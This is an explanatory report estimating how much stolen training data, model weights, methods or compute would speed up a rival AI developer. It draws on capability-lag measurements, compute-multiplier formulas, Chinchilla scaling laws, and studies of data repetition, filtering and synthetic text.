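# How much stolen data helps a rival build frontier AI

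## What can be stolen from an AI lab, and how is its value to a rival measured?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. Only a few companies make them, and the research group Epoch AI found that every model at the very front since 2023 has come from the United States. These companies keep much of their work secret, and they fear losing four things to a rival: data, finished models, research methods and computing power. A rival here is a competing developer, or a state behind one, that lacks the asset in question and would use it to train or run its own models. How much a theft would help depends on the asset's role in making a model and on what the rival already has. Data is an especially broad category, which includes web pages that anyone can download, exercises that a company paid physicists to write, a chatbot's answers, and customers' private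 conversations.

### From raw text to a finished model

Training begins with a neural network whose weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, are random. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text and code through the network. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word.) At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised the probability of the token that did come next. After enough repetitions, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help it predict the next token.

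The text used at this stage, the pre-training corpus, is the largest set of files a thief might want from a lab. Much of the raw material is public. The developer's own contribution is filtering out junk, choosing the ratio of code to prose, and increasingly using models to rewrite old text or write new text (synthetic data).

After pre-training, a model continues whatever text it is given, so it may not answer a question. Supervised fine-tuning turns it into an assistant. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but from a much smaller set of worked examples, each pairing a request with a good response. Then comes reinforcement learning. The model tries a task many times, its attempts are scored by a program or against a grading rubric, and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a coding task, the check may simply be whether the model's code passes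 its tests. A simulated task with such a check built in is called a reinforcement learning environment. Post-training data consists of these environments, rubrics, worked examples and records of which answers people preferred. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains to techniques applied after the initial training, though spending more on the initial training still helps.

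Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Once the company sells access, there are also model outputs and user records. Every paying customer receives outputs, so a rival can collect them without breaking into anything and train its own model on them, which developers call distillation. The outputs are less useful for this when the developer hides the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer, as many do. User records include customers' prompts, files and account details. An ordinary data breach exposes these records, and they are not used in training unless the company chooses to include them.

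Algorithmic insights and compute don't belong to any one stage. Algorithmic insights are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models, including what the lab tried and gave up on. Some of this knowledge is in code and documents, and some is only in researchers' heads. It is expensive to find. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most of the computing budget at AI labs goes to experiments. Compute is the processing itself, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Unlike the other assets, it can't be copied. A stolen chip disappears from its owner's racks and can still do only one job at a time.

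The other assets can be separated from one another. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights, which anyone may download and run, from open source, which adds the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them includes the data recipe required by the formal definition of open source. So a developer can publish its weights and still keep its data secret. A thief who took only the weights of a closed model would be in much the same position as someone who downloads an open one, able to run and modify the model but not to see what it was trained on.

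### What the rival could have had anyway

A stolen asset's marginal value to a rival is the difference between what the rival can do with the asset and what it could have done without it, by lawful or other means, in the same period. The price the owner paid for the asset is a poor guide to this value.

Stolen weights lose value to a rival as better free models appear. In March 2023, the weights of the original GPT-4 would have been very valuable to almost any rival. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, an enormous amount at the time. But in April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K2.6 online for anyone to use. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-4 scores about 126 and Kimi K2.6 about 152. By comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are 8 points apart. A rival that wanted a good general model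 would then have had no reason to use the stolen weights. They wouldn't be a good starting point either, because an earlier free model, Kimi K2.5, scores 148 and took less than a third of GPT-4's training compute.

Cases where a small theft is worth a lot are harder to document. But a page of notes recording that a promising training method fails at large scale would be easy to copy, and might save a rival a very expensive experiment.

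The second half of the definition is hard to measure because nobody observes what the rival would have done without the theft. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs had their own within months. Someone who had stolen the recipe on release day would have gained those months, but the advantage would have ended once everyone else caught up.

### Turning a saving in compute into months

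Researchers often express an improvement in training as a compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If better data has a multiplier of 3, a lab using it needs only 10^25 FLOP to reach a capability that would otherwise take 3 × 10^25. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho defines effective compute as the multiplier times the compute actually used. This definition lets us measure the value of stolen data, stolen methods and extra chips in the same unit.

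Multipliers are hard to picture, and months are easier. Suppose the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year, counting hardware and methods together. After *t* months it has grown by g^(t/12). A theft that multiplies the rival's effective compute by *m* is therefore worth the number of months in which the frontier grows by *m* on its own. Setting g^(t/12) equal to *m* and taking logarithms gives:

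months gained = 12 × ln(m) / ln(g)

With m = 3 and g = 12, ln(3) is 1.10 and ln(12) is 2.48. Their ratio is 0.44, so the gain is 12 × 0.44, or about 5 months. Because of the logarithm, a multiplier of 9 gains only twice as many months as a multiplier of 3.

The uncertain input is *g*, which combines growth in training compute with improvements in methods and data. The compute growth is fairly well established. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The contribution from methods and data is less certain. Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and Ho adds that the guess might change from one day to the next. Older estimates are lower and closer together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three: an earlier Epoch figure in which the compute needed halves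 every eight months (about 2.8× a year), a guess of about 4× by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3× by Gundlach and colleagues.

| Training compute, per year | Methods and data, per year | g | Months gained if m = 3 | Months gained if m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2× | 8 | 6.3 | 13.3 |
| 4× | 3× | 12 | 5.3 | 11.1 |
| 5× | 3× | 15 | 4.9 | 10.2 |
| 5× | 10× | 50 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
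| 6× | 50× | 300 | 2.3 | 4.8 |

Epoch's current central figures give *g* = 50, at which a threefold saving is worth a little over three months. A value of 12 is near the slow end, so it somewhat overstates the value of the theft, because the faster the frontier moves, the sooner it makes the same gain anyway. Still, the uncertainty in *g* matters less than its range suggests, since *g* varies nearly fortyfold across the table while the months vary by less than a factor of three.

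The formula simplifies in three ways. It measures time at the frontier's pace, so it understates the time saved by a rival whose own effective compute grows more slowly. It also treats a multiplier as one fixed number, although multipliers can change greatly with scale. When researchers compared the modern Transformer with the older LSTM, the saving was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at thirty times that scale, so a multiplier from a small experiment may not hold in a frontier-sized run. Finally, the formula leaves out the time the rival needs to train something with the stolen asset before it benefits, which can itself be months.

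### How far behind rivals are

The second yardstick is capability lag, the time between a leading model reaching a level of capability and a rival's model reaching it. Measuring it requires no theory of compute. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. For open-weight models since January 2026, it measured an average lag of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

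Part of the disagreement is about which models are compared. Ergo is open and American, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is Chinese and closed, so the "Chinese" and "open-weight" groups overlap but have different members. The date of the reading also matters. Raschka takes an open model's score on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis and counts back to the first public closed model that matched it. By that method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days behind because no better open model had been released, and the figure will keep rising until one is. A reading taken just after a launch will therefore differ from an average over a year.

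A gap in points also doesn't convert consistently into a gap in months. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models. At that pace 8 points would take about seven months, but Epoch puts the gap at four. Uneven releases probably account for some of the difference. Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model with a slightly higher score. It was then 6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to nearly 8 points, but the lag in months, measured back to a closed model with a similar score, did not change. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the 8-point gap.

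How far behind a rival appears depends even more on the choice of tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, soon after its release. The model looked about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own suite, which was fixed in advance and includes unpublished tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% against 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but on PortBench, a private programming test, it scored 44% against 60%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also reports larger gaps on private tests, at 8 to 10 months compared with 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they can see, so private tests probably measure general ability more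 accurately.

Lags also differ between skills. Even within hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found open-weight models only 4 to 5 months behind on narrow tasks, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a broader index.

All of these lags are measured backward, but a stolen asset changes when the rival will reach today's frontier, so a forward estimate is arguably more useful for judging a theft. The blogger scaling01 (2026) made both kinds of estimate in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI when measured backward (and only 1.2 to 1.6 on an Artificial Analysis index), but the trend implied that Chinese models would need 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April. That forecast may have been too long.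 By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 in November. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists Fable 5.1 at 164 on the ECI, above scaling01's estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview. If the two indexes agree about Kimi, which they have not always done, Chinese models took about seven months to match Mythos Preview.

Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A thief inside a lab could take an unreleased model, so the gap that theft might close is probably larger than the gap between public releases.

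### Why a lag does not identify its cause

A short lag can reflect a rival's own engineering as well as what it has taken, so the lag alone doesn't show how much was taken. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Nathan Lambert thinks the gap has shrunk from a debated 6 to 9 months to perhaps 3 to 5, but he credits Kimi K3 to competent scaling of known ingredients such as data, algorithms and environments.

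In 2025, by Epoch AI's count, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. By the conversion formula, a rival with a tenth of the frontier's effective compute, and otherwise equal, should trail by about 11 months at g = 12, or 7 at g = 50. The open-weight lags are only three to four months, so something other than compute seems to be shortening them. Rivals could be training on American models' answers, copying published methods or inventing better ones. The measured lag would also be shorter than the real one if rivals tuned their models to public benchmarks or American labs held back their best models. The spending comparison is itself limited, because total spending is only a rough proxy for the compute behind one model and the figures exclude Moonshot, which made the leading open model. Separating these causes takes more than the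 measured lag; the most useful evidence would come from experiments that train similar models with and without the asset in question.

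## What do scaling laws say more training text is worth?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts how good a larger model will be from its size and the amount of text it trains on. We can estimate the value of a stolen pre-training corpus by comparing the formula's predictions for a rival's compute with and without the stolen text added to its own. For most rivals, the predicted difference is tiny. It is still modest for a rival that has to reuse its own text several times, though the evidence for that case is weaker.

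### The formula and its constants

Scaling laws predict loss, which measures how badly a model guesses text. Loss is the average, over all tokens in the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. A loss of 1.82 is about what you'd get by guessing among six equally likely tokens every time.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (a parameter is one of the model's weights) on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one formula to the final losses:

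L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the lowest loss any model can reach, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too little text. Both terms shrink slowly as *N* and *D* grow. With β near 0.37, doubling the text reduces the text term by only about a fifth.

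The original constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original charts, and their refit gave quite different constants. The original team had averaged its errors instead of summing them, so its fitting software stopped too early. One clue was that the confidence intervals were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

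| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Most of the change is in the text term. At 13 trillion tokens it is 0.076 with the original constants and 0.033 with the corrected ones, so the original constants make text look more than twice as important at that scale. The original constants also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit gives about 20, which matches the original team's other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the ratio varies as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so it hardly changes with the compute budget C, because α and β are nearly equal in the corrected fit.

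### More text on a fixed budget

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. If compute is fixed, every extra token has to come out of the model's size. The lowest loss is at the point where shifting a little compute from parameters to text gains exactly as much as it loses, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Twenty tokens per parameter is close to that point. Substituting N = D/20 gives C = 0.3D², so a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP needs about 13 trillion tokens. The corrected constants show what happens to either side of that figure:

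| Training tokens | Parameters | Model-size term | Text term | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 1.67 trillion | 0.0271 | 0.0472 | 0.0743 |
| 13 trillion | 0.64 trillion | 0.0377 | 0.0333 | 0.0710 |
| 15 trillion | 0.56 trillion | 0.0396 | 0.0316 | 0.0712 |
| 30 trillion | 0.28 trillion | 0.0505 | 0.0245 | 0.0750 |

A rival that already holds 15 trillion tokens gains almost nothing from a stolen corpus at this budget. If it trained on 30 trillion instead, its model would be slightly worse. (The stolen text might be better than its own, which is a separate matter from having more of it.)

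Even with only 5 trillion tokens, a rival isn't at much of a disadvantage. At the best ratio of parameters to tokens, the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.178, where C is compute and the exponent is αβ/(α+β), so any gap in loss can be expressed as a difference in compute. The gap between the first two rows is equivalent to a difference of about 1.3 times in compute. With the original constants, the best corpus size would be about 27 trillion tokens. A rival with 15 trillion would fall short of that, but would need only about 11% more compute to make up the difference.

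Gopher, the most famous case of too little text, is much larger, with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. By the corrected constants, that change was worth about 2.3 times the compute. But the same lab trained both models, and in 2021 it lacked the scaling law rather than the text, so stolen text would not have solved its problem.

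### Using the same text several times

At 10^27 FLOP, the best corpus is about 58 trillion tokens, for a model of 2.9 trillion parameters. A rival with 15 trillion tokens has to make about four passes, or epochs, through its text to reach that total.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what that costs. They used nested subsets of a public web corpus, so that a model with 8.7 billion parameters could go through 178 billion tokens once while an identical one went through 44 billion tokens four times. The second finished with a loss only 0.5% higher. They found useful gains up to about 16 epochs and very little after that. Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

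D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

*U* is the unique text, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. For the rival, U is 15 trillion and R is 2.85, which makes D′ about 54 trillion, close to the 58 trillion it wanted. The 4 trillion shortfall raises its loss by about 0.0005, which 7% more compute would offset. By the conversion formula with *g* = 12, 43 trillion fresh stolen tokens would therefore have saved this rival about ten days.

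That is probably too optimistic. By the corrected constants, the 8.7-billion-parameter model would have needed roughly 20% more compute to make up half a percent of loss, because further improvements take much more compute when loss is already close to its minimum. The formula also cannot represent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the fit left out most of the runs where this happened.

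*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla formula, based on experiments with hundreds of models of up to a billion parameters. In its simplest version, the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, so the same repetition hurts a larger model more. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the best choice under the plain Chinchilla formula is 700 million parameters and ten epochs. Under the new law it is 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. When both models were trained, the larger one reached a lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss), 17.7 against 20.4. A rival that is short of text should apparently build a bigger model before it repeats the text many more times.

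Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly by comparing runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text at the same model size. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. At up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs. Their results also explain why earlier papers disagreed about large models. When every model trained on the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. When the amount of text grew with model size, the best number for web text stayed near four.

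*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives the most pessimistic estimate. It fits a scaling law to models of up to 600 million parameters. In that law, repeating text helps less as models grow, so four epochs is the right number only near 3 billion parameters. If I apply the law to the rival's 2.9-trillion-parameter model, repetition is worth at most about a fifth more text, however long the model trains.

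Chai and Xiong dispute the method behind this kind of estimate. They argue that working backwards from a fitted curve magnifies small errors. When they read values directly off measured runs, repetition became more useful as tokens per parameter rose, whereas under Qin's law it becomes less useful.

None of these experiments comes near frontier size, so the rival's 10^27 run is best treated as a range:

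| Assumption about the rival's 15 trillion tokens | Extra loss | Compute needed to make it up | Months, g = 12 | Months, g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four epochs, by the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.0005 | 1.07× | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Four epochs, with repeated tokens worth half | 0.0036 | 1.6× | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| One epoch, with an 11-trillion-parameter model | 0.0039 | 1.7× | 2.4 | 1.6 |

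The last row is a rough ceiling, because however badly repetition works, the rival can train on its text once and spend the rest of its compute on a bigger model. It may need to do this for a very large run. Chai and Xiong estimate that four epochs carry a loss penalty of about 0.01 bits per byte whatever the model's size, or about 0.03 in the units used here. That hardly matters for a small model, but it is more than the entire text term of the 10^27 run, so repeating would do more harm than good there. However, this assumes that their fit holds for models 8,000 times larger than the ones it was based on, and at 8.7 billion parameters the penalty was already only about a third as large.

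The ceiling isn't firm either. An 11-trillion-parameter model would cost about four times as much to run, and it would have barely more than one training token per parameter, a range where the Chinchilla formula is less reliable. In the formula, a shortage of text adds the same amount to the loss at every model size, but *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the increase is greater for larger models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further it extrapolates. A true value of 2× or 3× wouldn't be very surprising.

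### Replacing text with compute

Developers can also get more out of limited text, usually by using more compute. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. The standard recipe soon overfitted, so they raised weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero and so discourages memorising, to about 30 times its usual value. Results then kept improving as the models got larger. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further.

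Extrapolated to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, the combination matched the standard recipe trained on 5.17 times as much text. The best group that was trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the standard recipe trained on 3.75 times as much. Running five models for every answer takes more compute than running one, but a single small model can be trained on a group's outputs. One with 300 million parameters kept 83% of the benefit from a group of eight.

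Their largest test used 1.6 billion tokens, so the multiplier may not hold at 15 trillion. The benefit of weight decay looks more dependable, since Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. Xu and colleagues got a further gain, worth about 1.3 times as much text, by also training the model on copies of the text with random words hidden. A rival could use all of these methods instead of stealing a corpus if it had spare compute. Without it, the rival couldn't use them, but its runs would be smaller and need less text.

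### When would a rival run short?

That depends on how much text the rival can collect for free. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, holds about 130 trillion. The paper estimates that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on. Common Crawl alone might therefore supply 13 to 52 trillion usable tokens, or fewer once duplicates are removed. The rival with 15 trillion is near the bottom of that range.

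The headline number in the revised estimate, as given in Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. It already allows for several epochs, so the unique usable text is more like 100 trillion. Because C = 0.3D², four epochs let a rival use sixteen times as much compute before it runs short:

| Unique text held | Largest run with one epoch | Largest run with four epochs |
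|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 15 trillion tokens | 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 50 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 100 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP |

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, frontier runs at the Chinchilla ratio would need more than four passes over a 15-trillion-token dataset about six months after Grok 4, and over a 50-trillion-token dataset about two years after it. These dates apply to a rival that keeps up with frontier compute. Kimi K2.5, by contrast, used less than a third of GPT-4's compute and would have needed under 5 trillion tokens at the same ratio.

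But developers often train on far more text than that ratio suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company with many users would rather have a smaller model that is cheap to run, and it trains that model on extra text to make up for its size. Meta's Llama 3-70B used about ten times the Chinchilla ratio. At 200 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP needs 41 trillion tokens, so the rival with 15 trillion would go through its text about three times. A run of 10^27 FLOP needs 183 trillion tokens, or about twelve passes through the same text.

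Twelve epochs is a lot, even though Chai and Xiong found that models with more tokens per parameter tolerate more repetition. At 300 tokens per parameter, they found that repeated tokens kept half their value for about ten epochs. This rival could therefore use more text. But 183 trillion tokens is near the top of the plausible range for all usable text on the indexed web, so the lab it stole from would probably be repeating text too, and much of the stolen text would be web pages the rival already had.

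### Benchmarks and rare subjects

These figures are all based on how much extra text lowers a model's average loss, but people buy models for their skill at real tasks. If that skill didn't follow loss, a stolen corpus could be worth much more than estimated here.

In small models, lower loss goes with better benchmark results. Qin and colleagues compared models trained on fresh, repeated and paraphrased text, and the benchmark results for all of them fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. Kim and colleagues chose their best training recipes by loss alone, before looking at benchmarks. Their best group of models beat their best model from the standard recipe by an average of 9% across three benchmarks.

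Loss is less closely linked to benchmark scores when the differences in loss are small. In a comparison by Lovelace and colleagues, a model with a perplexity of 19.3 did slightly worse on a set of 19 tasks than one with a perplexity of 20.4, although lower perplexity means lower loss. Xu and colleagues' hidden-word training lowered loss by only 0.03 in their largest model, yet it raised the score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, by 10.2 points, while two of the eight measures did not improve. The gaps in loss for the rival's 10^27 run are even smaller, at 0.004 or less, so its benchmark scores could easily rise or fall.

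Rare subjects are a better reason to doubt the average. Suppose a subject makes up a thousandth of all text, and a stolen collection lowers the model's loss on it by 0.5, a huge improvement. The average loss falls by only 0.0005, the same amount the rival lost by repeating its whole corpus in the most optimistic case. A scaling law for general text would therefore show almost no benefit from a theft that greatly improved the model on that subject.

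Such shortages exist in some languages. Muennighoff and colleagues found only about 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian in a filtered web corpus. Code is a different case because it loses value faster with repetition than web text does. When Chai and Xiong trained models on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, twelve epochs of web text still beat one, but twelve epochs of code were clearly worse than one.

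Even here, a small amount of text can help a rival a lot. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token maths collection. With smaller training batches, repeated epochs and a group of eight models, they averaged 40.6% on three maths tests. One model trained on the full collection with the usual settings got 39.2%. So stealing only a twentieth of that collection could have given a rival most of its value, provided the rival was willing to train and run eight models. For a subject with almost no public text, even those few billion tokens may be hard to find, and a small stolen collection could then be worth more to a rival than trillions of tokens of ordinary web pages.

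## How much does better text save, and can a rival make its own?

Scaling laws measure text only by its number of tokens. But two corpora of the same size can produce very different models, and training on the better one has an effect like multiplying the compute. A rival might therefore benefit from stealing better text even if it would gain little from more text of the same quality.

A rival can now train on very good corpora that researchers release for free, instead of on raw web pages. Compared with those corpora, a leading lab's private corpus would probably cut the compute a rival needs by a factor of 1.5 to 3, which would save roughly one to five months. The evidence for that factor is indirect.

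### How developers filter the web

Most labs keep their filtering methods secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published all of its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute started with 253 billion documents from Common Crawl and removed 85% of them with simple rules. The rules dropped spam, adult sites, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and anything not in English.

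Next they removed duplicates, since the same page appears in many crawls and on many sites. Two-thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others. Of the rest, 23% were near-copies, such as the same article under different headers. A third pass cut long passages that recur across documents. About 9.7 billion documents remained.

A quality classifier, a small, fast model trained to tell good examples from ordinary web pages, then scored each page. The good examples were mostly explanations and chatbot conversations, so a high score roughly means that a page reads like a helpful answer.

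The last step was to choose the proportions of topics and sources. They trained many models of only 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and fitted formulas to predict how any other mixture would perform. The chosen mixture had far more science and programming than the web does. Within a topic, they repeated the best pages; one example drops the worst 40% and uses the best 5% seven times. The final corpus had 5.9 trillion tokens, about three-quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic PDFs and code.

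Running a filter is cheap. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that classifying 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. That comes to $12,000 at the rate Ettinger and colleagues assume, $2 per chip-hour. Finding out which filter to run costs more, because each test requires training a model.

### Experiments that change only the text

Researchers measure the value of the text alone by keeping the model and training method fixed and changing the corpus. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard test of this kind and reported 416 experiments. With models of 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens, changing only the details of the classifier used to filter text for quality moved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, from 35% to 44%. A very simple classifier worked best, and human judgments of quality were of little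 use. Corpora ranked in much the same order whether the models had 400 million parameters or 7 billion, so a rival can do much of this research with small models.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, a free corpus released in 2024, scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train. FineWeb-Edu, another free corpus from 2024, consists of web pages that were automatically classified as educational. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on it needed almost ten times fewer tokens to match the MMLU score of a model trained on an older corpus.

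MMLU is biased toward educational text, however. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared the two corpora at 350 billion tokens each and found that training on FineWeb-Edu gave higher scores on academic tests, while training on DCLM gave higher scores on tests of common sense. A multiplier of ten on one test can therefore be much smaller on another.

Newer filters have added less. The corpus in *CuraWeb* (2026) beat DCLM by 1.8 points after 200 billion tokens and by just under 2 points after a trillion. *OPUS* (2026) describes a method that picks the most useful text during training. With 30 billion tokens chosen this way, a model the size of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) often matched models trained on 60 billion tokens chosen at random.

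The saving seems much larger for Olmo 3. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold efficiency gain as an upper bound, because the developers also trained on the output of stronger models. Reasoning traces, some of them generated by Google's Gemini, made up about 8% of a later training stage of 100 billion tokens.

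A sixfold reduction in tokens is also worth less than a sixfold increase in compute. Both models were trained on far more text than is efficient for their size, and the last trillions of tokens improved them little. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, training a 32-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens instead of 6 trillion lowers its loss by only about 0.02. A developer free to choose the model's size could get the same improvement with about 2.4 times the compute. The same correction reduces the factor of 6.6 in the Llama 3 comparison to about 2.6.

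### Text written by models

Filtering can only select from what people have already written. Most large developers now add synthetic data, and the most common method is to rewrite web pages. A model, called the generator, restates the content of each page as a tutorial, a list of questions and answers, a table or a worked maths problem. The facts come from the page, so the generator doesn't need to know much.

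Textbook-style material relies more on the knowledge of the model that writes it. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, drew keywords from web pages and had a 7-billion-parameter model write chapters about them, often with exercises. Developers can also generate new problems from existing ones. Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 practice problems that come with MATH, a test of competition maths, then added solutions written as Python programs and as conversations. Brief training on an equal mix of this material and web text raised a model's MATH score by 13 points. Some of that gain must come from the new problems' similarity to the test.

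The last step is to test whether the new text improves a model. For each candidate dataset, the Olmo team usually took a partly trained model, trained it further on 5 billion tokens of the new text and 5 billion of web text, and compared it with a copy trained further on 10 billion tokens of web text. Simpler checks, such as whether each solution is complete, can mislead. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had two small models write maths problems with solutions. Qwen 3 wrote both parts every time, while SmolLM2 finished the solution only 68% of the time, yet SmolLM2's text produced better models. This is probably because its text was more varied. In a larger sample, more than three-quarters of Qwen 3's outputs began in exactly the same way.

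Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. When the supply of text was large, a mix of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training. But their web text was unfiltered, so part of the gain came from cleaning up text that a filter would have caught. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, and textbook-style text alone was worse.

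Niklaus and colleagues compared their data with DCLM, a tougher baseline. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. The DCLM models scored 13.8, and those trained on the best mix, equal parts filtered web pages and pages rewritten as tables, scored 17.2. Replacing half of a high-quality corpus with rewritten low-quality pages also raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0. A rival short of good text can therefore make more by rewriting pages that a filter would throw away.

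The two studies differ on the best share of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues settled on about 30%, while Niklaus and colleagues got their best results at 60% to 80%. Most of the gap is probably because Kang's group measured loss on ordinary writing, while Niklaus's group used mostly question-answering tests, which rewritten pages resemble. On two tests of everyday reasoning, the rewritten text did worse than DCLM.

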